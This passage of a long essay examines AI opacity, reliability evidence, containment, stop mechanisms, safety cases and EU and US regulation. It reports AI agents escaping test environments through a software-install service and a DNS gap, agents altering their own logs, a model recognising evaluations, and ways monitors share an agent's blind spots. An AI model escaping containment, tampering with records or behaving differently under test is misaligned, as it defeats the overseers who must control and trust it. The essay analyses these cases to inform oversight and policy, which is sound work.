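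2. Set bounds on the opacity that belongs to the model itself, for instance by restricting what it may do alone.
3. Place trust in institutions that audit the system and let people challenge its decisions.

The institutions then return to the first stage as technology and expectations change. At every stage, the framework adapts explanations to their audience. An engineer may need details of how the model's behaviour is drifting, while a patient needs to know what a result means and whom to ask about it.

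For the first stage, Herrera and Calderón describe a welfare agency whose algorithm rejects applicants without explanation. An audit finds unclear language, missing documents and no way to appeal. The agency then gives specific reasons, cites the rules and lets applicants appeal. The algorithm is as complex as before, but applicants can now contest its decisions. In their other main example, radiologists use a deep-learning model that even its developers can't interpret. Hospital rules restrict its use without a doctor and require a record of every diagnostic decision, and patients can always consult a human expert.

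They compare this to vaccination, since most people trust vaccines without knowing the biochemistry. The comparison is reasonable, but public trust in vaccines also rests on trials that measured what the vaccines do, and on authorities that can withdraw them. An institution can't replace that evidence with good procedures. OpenAI's monitoring tools and on-call staff, for example, did not prevent the break-in at Hugging Face.

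The radiology example is also easier than many others, because a doctor stands between the model and the patient. Much of the safety comes from restricting the model's autonomy, and LoBOX offers less once an organisation wants to remove the doctor. The examples are illustrations, so they don't show that hospitals with such rules catch more errors than those without. Herrera and Calderón somewhat overstate the case when they call honest opacity "an institutional achievement". It seems more accurate to call honesty about what nobody understands an achievement, and one that gives the institution a reason to limit what the system may do.

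### Opacity and people's control over their own lives

An opaque system could undermine people's personal autonomy even if it is accurate, fair and well supervised. In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, Vaassen (2022) argues that such a system can prevent people from shaping their lives according to their own plans. Personal autonomy is a person's ability to pursue their goals through deliberate action, as distinct from a machine's capacity to act without a human.

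Suppose an employer's algorithm rejects someone because of weak references. If she knows this, she can look for better ones before she applies again, but otherwise she may spend two years on another degree that makes no difference. Even if the algorithm was right to reject her both times and an appeal would confirm the result, she lost the chance to improve her application because she didn't know the reason.

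On Vaassen's practical account, a factor explains a decision if changing it, while leaving the other causes alone, would change the decision or its likelihood. The applicant doesn't need to know how the program stores information about references, just as anyone can use a volume control without understanding the electronics. The account also answers the complaint that people hold machines to a higher standard than human beings. A hiring committee can say that the references were unconvincing without describing what happened in its members' brains, and Vaassen asks only for the same kind of explanation from an algorithm.

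He defines opacity as the degree to which a person cannot grasp such causes, which ties it more closely to explainability than most regulators' concerns do. He also points out that an explanation can come beforehand. Someone who plans to apply next year can ask which factors will count, and needs the answer in time to act on it.

For life-changing decisions, a regulator might require organisations to publish in advance which factors matter most and which of them people can realistically change. Some applicants will use this knowledge to game the system. That is a real problem if the program relies on something as superficial as clothing, but a smaller one if it relies on references or debts, because people who get better references or reduce their debts have usually become better candidates. The requirement does little for someone harmed by an AI agent without warning, because she never knew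 there was a decision to prepare for.

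## What can justify running a system that nobody fully understands?

Doctors treated pain with aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it works. They have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, though its mechanism is still uncertain. *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) argues that this practice is sound because evidence that a treatment works matters more than an explanation of why, and that hospitals should judge AI the same way.

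Part of his case is that medical explanations are often incomplete or wrong, and a convincing one can do harm. In the 1980s, doctors commonly gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats. Survivors with many such heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, so a regulator who asked why the drugs should save lives would have received a good explanation. But when researchers later compared the drugs with a placebo in a large American trial, patients on two of them died at more than twice the rate of patients on the placebo.

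Suppose an opaque program for reading scans misses 5 cancers in 100, and the best program that people can understand misses 15. A hospital that insists on the second program can give patients reasons for its results, but few patients could check them, and the hospital misses ten more cancers in every hundred.

Durán and Formanek give a philosophical version of this argument for computer simulations, the systems for which Humphreys defined opacity. In *Grounds for trust* (2018), they ask how scientists can learn anything from a program whose steps nobody can survey. They adapt *process reliabilism*, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. Someone with good eyesight is justified in believing that a bus is coming, even if they know nothing about the retina. For a simulation, Durán and Formanek accept four kinds of evidence of reliability:

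- tests of whether the program solves its equations correctly and matches measurements of the world;
- checks that the result survives small changes in the assumptions;
- the past successes and failures of similar programs;
- the knowledge of experts.

None of these justifications requires anyone to follow every calculation. But the first kind applies only partly to a neural network, because nobody wrote down equations for it to solve. Engineers can compare its outputs with the world but not with a full specification.

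The reliability view also applies in war. The Asser Institute (2024) summarises work by the legal scholars Jonathan Kwik and Tom van Engers on AI in weapons. Models simple enough to explain tend to predict less well, so weapons that use them tend to make more errors. But if nobody can explain how a weapon behaves, a court may regard its errors as unforeseeable, which makes it hard to hold the user responsible. An army that chooses the more reliable weapon may therefore harm fewer people by mistake, but the people it does harm may have nobody to hold responsible.

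Accuracy and readability do not always conflict. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that readable models are often as accurate as opaque ones when the data consists of meaningful items, such as a person's age and number of previous arrests. In such cases, reliability is no reason to accept opacity.

A system can also be reliable at the wrong task. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a program from the 1990s that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the records because hospitals had sent such patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home would have sent home some of the patients who most needed treatment. Tests on the same records would have counted these predictions as accurate. Researchers noticed the problem because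 a readable model trained on the same data contained the rule that asthma lowered the risk of death.

London's standard can deal with this case, because a clinical trial could measure what happens when doctors act on the predictions. But some patients in that trial might have died, whereas reading the rule put nobody at risk.

### People are opaque too

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that many demands for explainable AI apply a double standard. Nobody can trace a judge's sentence through the judge's neurons, and the reasons people give for their decisions are not always the real ones. In an experiment reported in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly preferred the pair on the far right. When asked why, none mentioned its position. Like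 Vaassen, Zerilli and colleagues conclude that people should ask a machine only for the sort of reasons they accept from one another.

This is a good answer to the claim that nobody should ever rely on an opaque decision-maker, but it doesn't establish that people and machines deserve the same trust after the same test. A British driving test takes about 40 minutes, yet a seventeen-year-old who passes may drive for fifty years. The examiner can accept such a small sample of driving because people already know a great deal about seventeen-year-olds. Nobody needs to test whether a learner who brakes for a pedestrian in a red coat will also brake for one in a green coat.

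Somebody does need to test a neural network. Its mistakes may depend on features that no human driver would notice, so its success in one situation is weaker evidence about the next than a human driver's would be. People may eventually learn enough about particular kinds of network to make assumptions about them similar to those they make about human drivers. But experience with one version may not carry over to another, and every copy of a network has the same flaws, which isn't true of learner drivers.

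### What a clean record proves

Without that background knowledge, an operator has to rely much more on the system's record. A short calculation shows how long the record needs to be. If each trial fails with probability p, and the trials are independent, the probability that n trials all succeed is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To rule out a failure rate of p with 95% confidence, a tester needs a clean record so long that a system with that failure rate would produce it no more than one time in 20:

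(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. The condition is therefore roughly

n ≥ 3 / p

If a system completes a number of independent trials without a failure, statisticians can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about three divided by that number. This is called the rule of three. A thousand trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%, and a system at that limit would fail about 300 times in 100,000 real tasks. Ruling out a failure rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

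One observed failure raises the number of trials required from 3/p to about 4.7/p, or roughly 47,000 to rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000. Missed failures also raise the number. If testers notice only two failures in five, about the rate at which participants in the Python study fixed silent defects, they need about 75,000 apparently clean trials to rule out the same failure rate.

The 95% figure can mislead because it describes the test, not the system. About one in 20 bad systems will pass by luck, so a developer who tests 20 versions and releases the one with the clean record has much weaker evidence than the calculation suggests.

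### The driverless-car record

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, they would have to cover

3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

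without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Deaths are so rare that estimating the rate itself to within 20% would take around 8.8 billion miles.

Less serious crashes are more frequent, so evidence about them accumulates much faster. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for the driverless-taxi company Waymo, compared human drivers with the company's cars, which had driven 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of the study period in January 2025. The human figures came from the same cities and similar roads. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or worse. The uncertainty range was wide, from 39% to 99%, but even a 39% reduction would be a large improvement.

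This is probably the best evidence that a machine with opaque parts can do a dangerous job better than people, but it has clear limits. At the national average, human drivers would have caused about 0.6 deaths over that distance, so cars no safer than average would have had a better than even chance of causing none. By September 2025, Waymo reported 127 million such miles, and its total has kept growing. Kalra and Paddock's test requires 275 million miles without a death. In January 2025, however, a speeding car hit stopped traffic in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and somebody in another car died. The death was plainly not Waymo's fault, but the national average includes deaths of that kind too. If that death counts, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.

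Waymo's record also depends on how the company operates its cars. Waymo chooses where they drive, and remote staff advise them in confusing situations. A company that copied the software without these arrangements could not rely on Waymo's figures.

An average can also hide a repeated flaw. In late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times since the school year began. Five of those cases came after Waymo changed the software to fix the problem. Nobody was hurt, so the violations did not worsen the injury statistics. Waymo recalled the software in December.

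### When the record stops being good evidence

The rule of three assumes that future trials are like past ones. But conditions can change quickly, as they did during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Traffic lights went out across much of the city, and some of Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. The cars had dealt with occasional broken lights before, but now they met hundreds at once, and the remote staff received too many requests for help at the same time.

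Updates cause a similar problem. An agent that handles 1,000 tasks a day needs a month to build up 30,000 clean ones. If its developer replaces the underlying model every month, each version is retired just as the evidence about it is complete, and strictly, the count restarts at zero. Testing the new version on stored cases from the old one helps, but those cases include only situations that have already come up.

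The method fails for very rare disasters. Aviation regulators want a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to be less likely than one in a billion per flight hour. Demonstrating this by flying would take three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Butler and Finelli made essentially this point about software in 1993. Engineers avoid this problem by combining the measured failure rates of separate parts with an understanding of how those parts interact. A large neural network has no parts whose failure rates anyone can measure separately and combine, so the reliability view is weakest for the most harmful failures.

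Passing tests can also be weaker evidence when a model recognises them. Suppose a model passes 30,000 trials but considers in 96% of them whether someone is evaluating it, as Claude Mythos 5.2 did in one test. If a cautious tester disregards those trials, the remaining 1,200 rule out only failure rates above one in 400. Disregarding them may be too strict, since a model can suspect a test and still behave normally. But if the suspicion changes its behaviour, more trials of the same kind will not help. Past failure rates are also almost irrelevant when an attacker searches for inputs that make the system fail.

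Medicine avoids much of this because a drug's composition stays the same from one month to the next, and a drug can't detect whether it is in a trial. Doctors also give it to one patient at a time, report side effects after approval and can stop prescribing it. London's comparison is therefore a better argument for using opaque systems under similar restrictions than for letting them run alone because they did well in a trial.

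### Limiting what the system can do

An operator who can't establish how often a system fails can still limit the damage a failure can do. Suppose the invoice agent can pay only suppliers on a fixed list, and the bank blocks any spending above £5,000 a day. Then the agent can lose at most £5,000 a day, whatever the network does. This limit can be checked without understanding the network, because the bank's software enforces it, and ordinary programmers can read and test that software.

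Wood and Rebera are more demanding, arguing that anyone who doesn't understand a system well enough to choose suitable limits should not deploy it. This is right about a weapon, because a commander has to know that pipes confuse it before deciding to keep it away from building sites. The argument is less convincing for a spending cap, because a cap limits the total damage whatever causes the error, not only in situations where someone expects one.

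Spending caps work well because money is easy to count, but nobody can set a similar cap on the harm an agent might do with access to a company's e-mail. Making its actions reversible can help, for instance by holding messages for an hour before sending them or moving deleted files to storage the agent can't reach. But holding a message only helps if someone notices the error within the hour, and nobody can make a leaked password secret again.

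Limits also have to withstand a capable system's attempts to get around them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment through a service that engineers had provided for installing software. Engineers should therefore test even the limits they consider firm, preferably with a system at least as capable as the one they need to contain.

### Widening authority in stages

An AI system can earn permission in stages, much as a new surgeon assists at operations before leading them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes three stages: research, use by employees, and release to the public. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to each new stage. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI has delayed some models that were not yet up to its safety standards, and GPT-6.1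 Astra was one of them.

*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes how OpenAI's safeguards change between research and internal use. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think that alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) can yet prevent harm by itself. It trains its most capable models without internet access, inside three layers of barriers. If a model passes review, employees use it in their daily work, where it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk, and it then depends less on isolation and more on alignment, monitoring and classifiers that block dangerous requests or actions.

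This order is sensible, but it makes the evidence harder to check as the stakes rise. In the first stage, the case for safety rests mostly on barriers that engineers can inspect and try to break. By the last stage, it depends heavily on how the model tends to behave with more freedom, and opacity makes that hard to judge. Good behaviour in an earlier stage is only a partial guide, because a model that has never had internet access has had no opportunity to misuse it.

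*Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes a 30 November statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the company will not use any model that advances the frontier for research on making future models more capable for 14 days after training it. This gives people time to study one model before using it to build the next. Two weeks is enough to find frequent problems, but finding rare ones would take far more trials on realistic tasks than anyone could run in that time.

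Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want evolving limits on how intelligent AI becomes compared with people because, they argue, something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", even if it is perfectly aligned. These limits are stricter than the reliability view requires. They are easiest to defend for systems that could overcome the restrictions people place on them, and much harder to defend for a program that reads scans.

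### Being able to stop

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent working on a training task that involved searching for information found a gap in the environment's DNS, the system that matches internet names with addresses, and used it to send a question to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, 日本時事新聞 reports. OpenAI had to stop the run, which took 2.5 hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch had failed.

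OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, and blocked the route at two independent layers. The pause is evidence that the company was willing to stop valuable work over a fairly minor breach, which it had not done after the alert in June. It is weaker evidence of what the company would do in the future, because the decision to pause was OpenAI's own.

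The company has since described a central stop system, Control Room, which covers models running across its research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives a limit of 35 seconds between the decision to intervene and the end of the model's output. The system acts where the models run, so it works even if a researcher hasn't written a working stop function. If Control Room breaks down, the models' output stops too. This is a good answer to Bainbridge's question about who notices a broken alarm, at least for this part of the process.

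Someone still has to decide to shut the system down. Under procedures OpenAI announced in August, software should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious, and staff then have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). An agent that takes one action a second could take 3,600 actions in that hour, and only 35 more in the 35 seconds Control Room needs to shut it down. OpenAI is trying to reduce those 35 seconds to zero, but finding suspicious behaviour sooner could prevent far more actions.

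Stopping a system can itself be dangerous. The Waymo cars that blocked junctions during the power cut had stopped, as a cautious designer might want a car to do when it cannot determine how to proceed. An agent that halts halfway through moving a customer database may leave two incomplete copies. An operator should therefore know what state the system will be in after it stops, and should practise stopping it before an emergency.

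### Safety cases

An operator that relies on several of these measures needs to show that together they are enough. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. It starts with a claim, divides it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. For the invoice agent, the main claim might be that wrong payments will never cost the company more than £5,000 in a day. That depends on three others:

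- The bank refuses any payment above the daily limit. The evidence is a set of test payments.
- The agent cannot change the limit or the list of suppliers. The evidence is a record of its permissions and the results of an attack by hired testers.
- It has no other way to spend money. The evidence is a list of every account and tool it can reach.

None of these claims is about the network's reasoning, so an opaque system can have a good safety case. The third claim is the easiest to get wrong, because it holds only if nobody has forgotten anything.

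*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) distinguishes several arguments that a developer can make in a safety case for an advanced AI system. The system may be incapable of causing a disaster, the developer's controls may prevent one even if the system tries to cause it, or the system may be trustworthy enough not to try. Opacity matters least for the argument from controls and most for the argument from trustworthiness, which is the one a developer needs when it wants to remove the controls.

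Safety cases are common in industries such as nuclear power, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments encourage AI companies to produce and share them. OpenAI now wants to require something similar before it continues any large reinforcement-learning run. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days into the September pause, calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The company doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new kinds of complexity. OpenAI is therefore training its models with weaker evidence of safety than it considers ideal.

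A safety case can also become mere paperwork. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had drawn up its safety case between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. Those involved had assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and this made them careless about an argument that was supposed to go beyond that record.

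The Nimrod's engineers could at least have traced the aircraft's fuel pipes. Reviewers of a neural network's safety case have fewer ways to find what its writers missed, so outsiders with access and a reason to find faults are more important here.

### Trained judgment

A safety case covers the conditions its writers foresaw, and somebody has to decide what to do in the others. Wood and Rebera argue that this takes practical judgment, which people develop through training and experience and can't reduce to a rulebook. For example, a targeting system might correctly identify an enemy soldier who can lawfully be attacked, but a person might see that he is bathing or sunning himself, and hesitate. The system is reliable at the task its designers gave it, but that task doesn't include deciding whether to attack.

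Their proposal begins with a default against using an opaque system unless it clearly improves on human action or on a more predictable machine. They also treat judgment as a resource that runs out. A commander who faces a growing attack may be able to handle the present threats but not a second front. If no predictable system or colleague can take over some of the work, she may let an opaque system shoot down incoming missiles and keep her attention for decisions that need it more. She should restrict where and for how long the system operates. If a subordinate is too tired or inexperienced to make such choices, a superior should make them.

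The proposal has the advantage of addressing what the human will do with the attention that automation saves, which many organisations don't consider when they remove a person from a task. Anthropic's testers became less vigilant over a long session, which also supports the idea that people's capacity for judgment can be used up.

It is unclear whether people can tell how much capacity they have left. Wood and Rebera imagine a meter that runs from 100 to 0 and say that someone who delegates work to an opaque system should end the day very near zero, because otherwise the delegation was unnecessary. This is meant to stop people from delegating too readily and losing their skills. But a commander near zero has almost nothing left to deal with a surprise, and she must still supervise the system she deployed. It would be wiser to aim for a safe margin, even if that meant delegating a little more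 than turned out to be necessary.

Wood and Rebera also claim that machines can't have this kind of judgment, because if people could write it down, they would already have programmed it into machines. This argument works against programs made of handwritten rules but is weak against neural networks, which learn patterns that nobody has written down and are opaque largely for that reason. There may be other reasons to think human judgment is special, such as people's capacity to take responsibility. Wood and Rebera offer no experiments showing that officers with better judgment make fewer mistakes with opaque systems. They present judgment as one of several layers of protection, which they compare to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes should not line up.

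### When the check is opaque too

Human judgment is too slow for much of what agents do, so operators add automated checks, which are often neural networks themselves. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI uses classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If the worry is that nobody understands the agent, guarding it with another system that nobody understands may seem pointless.

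The objection is partly right, but a check usually has a much narrower job than the agent. People can measure how well it does that job by giving it thousands of known attacks and harmless actions and counting its mistakes. The reliability view is stronger for a check than for the agent because each case has a definite answer.

A system can be unsafe even if each part tests well, because the parts may fail together. Suppose that, in separate tests, an agent does something harmful in 1% of its tasks and a check misses 10% of harmful actions. If the misses are unrelated to what caused the harm, harm goes unnoticed in one task in 1,000. But the check may use the same kind of model as the agent, with similar training. If whatever misleads the agent always misleads the check too, the figure is one in 100, the same as with no check. An operator who tests the two separately could easily miss this.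 It is better to test the check on harmful actions the agent has taken, although there may be few of these if the agent is well-behaved.

A check that works differently from the agent is less likely to share its mistakes. The bank's daily limit doesn't depend on a neural network, so an argument that persuades the agent to overpay doesn't affect the limit. Opaque checks can sometimes recognise subtle fraud that simple checks like this can't, so it makes sense to use both and let the simple one set the maximum loss.

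The same problem arises when OpenAI tests its isolation barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to escape. The models may find gaps that people would miss. But if they all overlook the same gap, the test won't reveal it, and a later model may be the first to find it. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI does not claim its barriers are impossible to breach, which is why it also monitors what happens inside them.

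## What do laws and official rules demand of opaque systems that act on their own?

OpenAI voluntarily decided to pause its training in September 2026, and it is working towards safety cases that no law requires. Laws and official rules can make some precautions compulsory. The laws and rules that affect opaque, autonomous systems deal with disclosure, explanation, supervision, limits on autonomy, or liability.

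Rules on disclosure and explanation can reduce opacity, but only for particular people, such as a regulator or a rejected applicant. Supervision rules work only if a person understands the system well enough to step in. Limits on autonomy restrict what a system can do without making it less opaque. Liability rules mostly decide who pays when a system does harm.

### When the EU's rules start

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because they are used in a field listed in Annex III. These fields include biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Others are high-risk because they are products, such as medical devices, that the safety laws listed in Annex I already cover, or because they help keep such products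 safe. The Act calls the company that develops a system its *provider* and the organisation that uses it the *deployer*.

Many of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The main reasons it gives are delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

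The standards matter because the Act's wording is very general. The Act presumes that a company complies if it follows an official standard. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had since published one standard, on quality management. Until the others appear, companies have to work out for themselves what terms such as "sufficiently transparent" mean. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the postponement gave the EU more time but did not fix this.

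Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption also covers new copies of the same type and model. A provider could therefore release an opaque system in November 2027 and keep selling it for years, as long as it made no significant design changes. Agents built on language models may lose the exemption sooner because developers often replace the underlying model. It is less clear whether retraining the same network on new data would count as a significant change.

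### Disclosure

Recital 72, in the AI Act's preamble, gives the "opacity and complexity" of some systems as a reason for requiring disclosure. Under Article 13, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its provider must supply instructions that state the system's accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it.

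The maker of a classifier that fails in fog would therefore have to tell its customers so. But if the errors depend on the make of the camera and nobody could have foreseen this, the maker doesn't have to disclose them. The instructions must also describe any features that help to explain the system's outputs, but only "where applicable", so a maker whose system has no such features can presumably leave that part out.

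Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, in logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. It specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as when each use began and ended and who verified the result, so a hiring agent's log might comply by listing actions without reasons. Article 12 also doesn't expressly require a log that the agent can't alter, which could matter a great deal because OpenAI's agents sometimes altered theirs.

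These duties make a system less opaque to its deployer when the provider knows something the deployer doesn't, but they help much less when the provider doesn't understand the system either.

In the United States, several states require disclosure from the companies that develop the most capable models, regardless of how customers use them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company gets around its supervision. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

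New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers above the same revenue threshold. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), these developers must publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

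Much of this is transparency about a company's conduct, which Kroll thought policy should demand. Outsiders can hold a company to its published framework, but the framework does not make the model any less opaque. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that even full access to a model's weights and training logs would not be enough if the model can recognise tests.

Reporting deadlines also depend on somebody noticing the incident. In California, the 15-day period starts when the developer discovers it. OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in at Hugging Face a week after it ended, and a period of this kind would have started only then. California also defines reportable incidents narrowly. An incident in which nobody was hurt would probably count only if it involved a catastrophic risk, for example if a model deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that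 showed such a risk had materially increased.

Audits could reveal more if auditors are allowed to compare a company's alerts with what its staff did about them. They could then find failures like those that preceded the break-in. Auditors who only check that the right documents exist could approve something like the Nimrod's safety case.

### Explanation

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-scoring company, had rated her as not creditworthy. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and said it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally, but argued that trade secrecy protected the rest.

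An Austrian court found in October 2019 that this explanation was insufficient, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the decision refused to do so. When she challenged the refusal, a Viennese court appointed an expert, who wanted the company to disclose the mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and other people's scores for comparison. The Viennese court also saw signs that the explanation was false, since her score suggested that her credit was very good.

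In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the company must explain to a woman the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in the words of the court's press release. The ruling came more than five years after the first court had decided in her favour. A complex formula would not be enough, because she might not understand it. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. Vaassen's practical account of explanation requires much the same thing.

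The words "actually applied" are important for opaque systems. If a second program supplies plausible reasons for a neural network's refusals, those reasons may not meet this standard. Rerunning the network with changed facts is more likely to meet it. The case concerned a credit score, and it is not yet clear how courts will apply the ruling to a large neural network. At the very least, a system is harder to use for such decisions if nobody can say truthfully what it responds to.

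The Court also limited trade secrecy as a defence. A company that relies on it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Stibbe's *CJEU confirms "right of explanation" in battle between trade secrets and algorithmic transparency* describes this as a new right for courts and authorities to obtain such information. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a trade secret. The German-language data protection site datenschutz-notizen reports that the ruling makes this law incompatible with EU law. The ruling can therefore remove opacity that comes from secrecy, at least for a judge.

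Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It covers nearly all the uses listed in Annex III, but only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right, so it probably adds the most for decisions that a person helps make, because the GDPR's rules concentrate on fully automated ones.

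It is uncertain whether people can use Article 86 yet. The postponement does not mention the chapter that contains it, so the article has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems start in December 2027. If someone relies on the article before then, the deployer will probably argue that the right doesn't exist yet.

BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, says that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge decisions effectively. This standard is sensible because an applicant who is told only that "experience" was a main element can't tell whether the agent misread her CV.

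### Supervision

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can supervise them effectively. The measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Supervisors must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- interpret its output correctly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
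- ignore, override or reverse its output;
- stop it in a safe state.

If Article 14 applied to the driverless cars that blocked junctions during the San Francisco power cut, the last requirement would cover them, because they stopped where it was not safe.

Article 14 requires that people be able to supervise a system, but sets no minimum share of errors they must catch. A provider could supply clear displays, a warning about automation bias and a stop button, and supervisors might still approve most of the dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal analysis, finds that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias, and that the duty to make people aware of it is hard to enforce. For example, a deployer can make even a well-designed display ineffective by giving one supervisor 2,000 decisions a day.

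For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist, at least two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The second check helps less if both people make the same mistakes, which is likely because they compare the same two similar faces. National or EU law can waive the second check for police and border authorities, whose mistakes can lead to an arrest.

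### How aviation links explanations to autonomy

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more specific about what greater autonomy requires. The second version of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, divides AI systems into three levels. At Level 1, the AI assists a person, either by presenting information (1A) or by helping them choose what to do (1B). At Level 2, it works with a person as a team, either carrying out set tasks under their supervision (2A) or sharing decisions with them (2B). At Level 3, it decides and acts by itself, and a person either can override it (3A) or can't (3B).

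For Level 1A, EASA relies mainly on its existing rules for displays and controls. From Level 1B upwards, developers must also show that the crew will get understandable explanations in time to use them. EASA separately treats explanations for engineers and accident investigators, who have much more time and can use more detail.

Developers must also provide *learning assurance*, which is evidence that the training process produced a dependable model. They define the conditions in which the system may operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, and test the model on data it has not seen. Someone must also monitor the system in operation to notice if it leaves those conditions. EASA accepts that people may not be able to open the "black box" far enough, and in that case it expects other protection, such as a conventional backup system.

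EASA's approach therefore requires more understanding as the AI takes over more of the work, and further safeguards where the AI can't be understood well enough. This seems a better model than a general duty to be transparent. But the 2024 paper gives detailed guidance only for Levels 1 and 2, not for the next level, where systems act by themselves. In November 2025, EASA began a consultation on turning its guidance into formal specifications. The AI Act leaves aviation largely to aviation regulators, but the 2026 amendments require the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it makes various aviation rules.

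### Limits on autonomy

The GDPR already limits the autonomy of systems that make important decisions about people. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. The preamble lists recruitment without human intervention as an example of such a decision.

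An organisation might try to avoid this rule by having an employee approve every decision. Data protection authorities say that human involvement must be meaningful, but its absence can be hard to prove, because a record of approvals looks much the same whether or not the employee thought about them. The Court of Justice's 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling also made the rule harder to avoid, by holding that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it.

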